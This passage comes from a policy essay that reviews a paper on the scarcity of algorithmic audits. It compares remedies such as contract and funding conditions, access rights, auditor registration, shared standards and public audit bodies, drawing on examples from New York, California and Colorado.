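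- Put publication in the contract before there are any findings to suppress.
- Pay for open methods and test data that don't depend on one supplier.

The evidence that such conditions work comes from other fields. In 2005, medical journal editors refused to publish clinical trials that had not been registered in advance, and registrations in the main American database tripled within two years. Compliance with policies that require free public access to research rose above 80% once funders tied it to grant payments. These examples show that people obey a condition when money or a career depends on it. But registering a trial or uploading an article is much easier than auditing a welfare model.

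The paper's own cases also show that money isn't enough. An international funder prompted the audit of the child-welfare model described earlier and obtained broad access to the data for the auditors, but nobody released the report. A funder has reason to keep a bad audit quiet, because it reflects on the decision to pay for the system. A commitment to publish the results is therefore at least as important as funding.

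The paper's central claim is that audits are scarce mainly for lack of funding. That may well be right, but even with more audits, some governments would be unable to act on the findings. In several projects the paper describes, the most important faults lay in the institutions around the model. A landslide warning is useless if the state can't get the message to a village and help people leave. An evaluation can document that problem, but only a government with enough staff and equipment can solve it.

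Eticas would probably win some of the new work, so funders should open it to competition. Buyers could attach the same conditions to any purchase. The city could include the cost of an annual audit in the price of the rent model, so nobody would have to ask for the money each year.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies bind different people, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Remedy | Main cost | Whom it binds | Evidence |
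|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Staff time and the secure handling of data | One supplier if the right is in a contract; every company in scope if it is in a law | A few cases in which auditors with legal or financial backing got records that others could not |
| Registration or accreditation | Fees and state staff | Auditors | None yet from California, whose registry may not open until 2029 |
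| Procurement and funding conditions | Part of each contract or grant | Suppliers and projects that want the money | Strong results in medical research; only scattered cases in AI |
| Shared standards | Experts' time and regular revision | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts them | Practitioners want them, but New York adopted a poor measure |
| Public audit bodies | Salaries and legal powers, at taxpayers' expense | Whoever the law puts under their authority | New York's comptroller found many faults that the responsible department had missed |

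The survey's respondents ranked accrediting auditors and certifying AI systems among the bottom three of 13 possible regulations. California has nevertheless started with auditor registration, which might deter frauds and make it easier to complain about bad auditors, but doesn't give auditors clients or access.

Unlike paid auditors, public audit bodies can choose whom to examine. This matters most for organisations that expect a bad result, since they are the least likely to commission an audit. In the survey, 73% of respondents preferred to give the job to existing agencies that know their own field, such as health or housing, rather than to one central regulator. These agencies would need to hire people who understand AI, as New York's experience without such staff shows.

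The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up are unlikely to provide the missing checks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the institutes' average budget at $10 million and describe them as designed for the most advanced models, with no tools for systems already in use. This is slightly unfair to the American institute, which organised the NIST workshops on monitoring, although studying how to monitor systems in use is very different from inspecting a particular one, such as a city's rent model.

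For public services, contract conditions are probably the best place to start. When a benefit office buys or renews software, it can demand records, notice of new versions, access for auditors and the right to publish the findings, all without anyone's permission. It may pay a higher price, and a supplier with many other customers may refuse. Suppliers would find it harder to refuse cities that buy together and use the same clauses.

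Private employers and lenders may have no public buyer or funder with power over them, so only a law can guarantee access. Its definition of a covered system shouldn't depend on how much weight a company claims to give a score. Colorado's definition is better than New York's in this respect because it covers any output that affects an important decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. An employer couldn't avoid the law just by giving a little more weight to the interview. If Colorado later decides to require audits, it could use that definition to set which systems need them.
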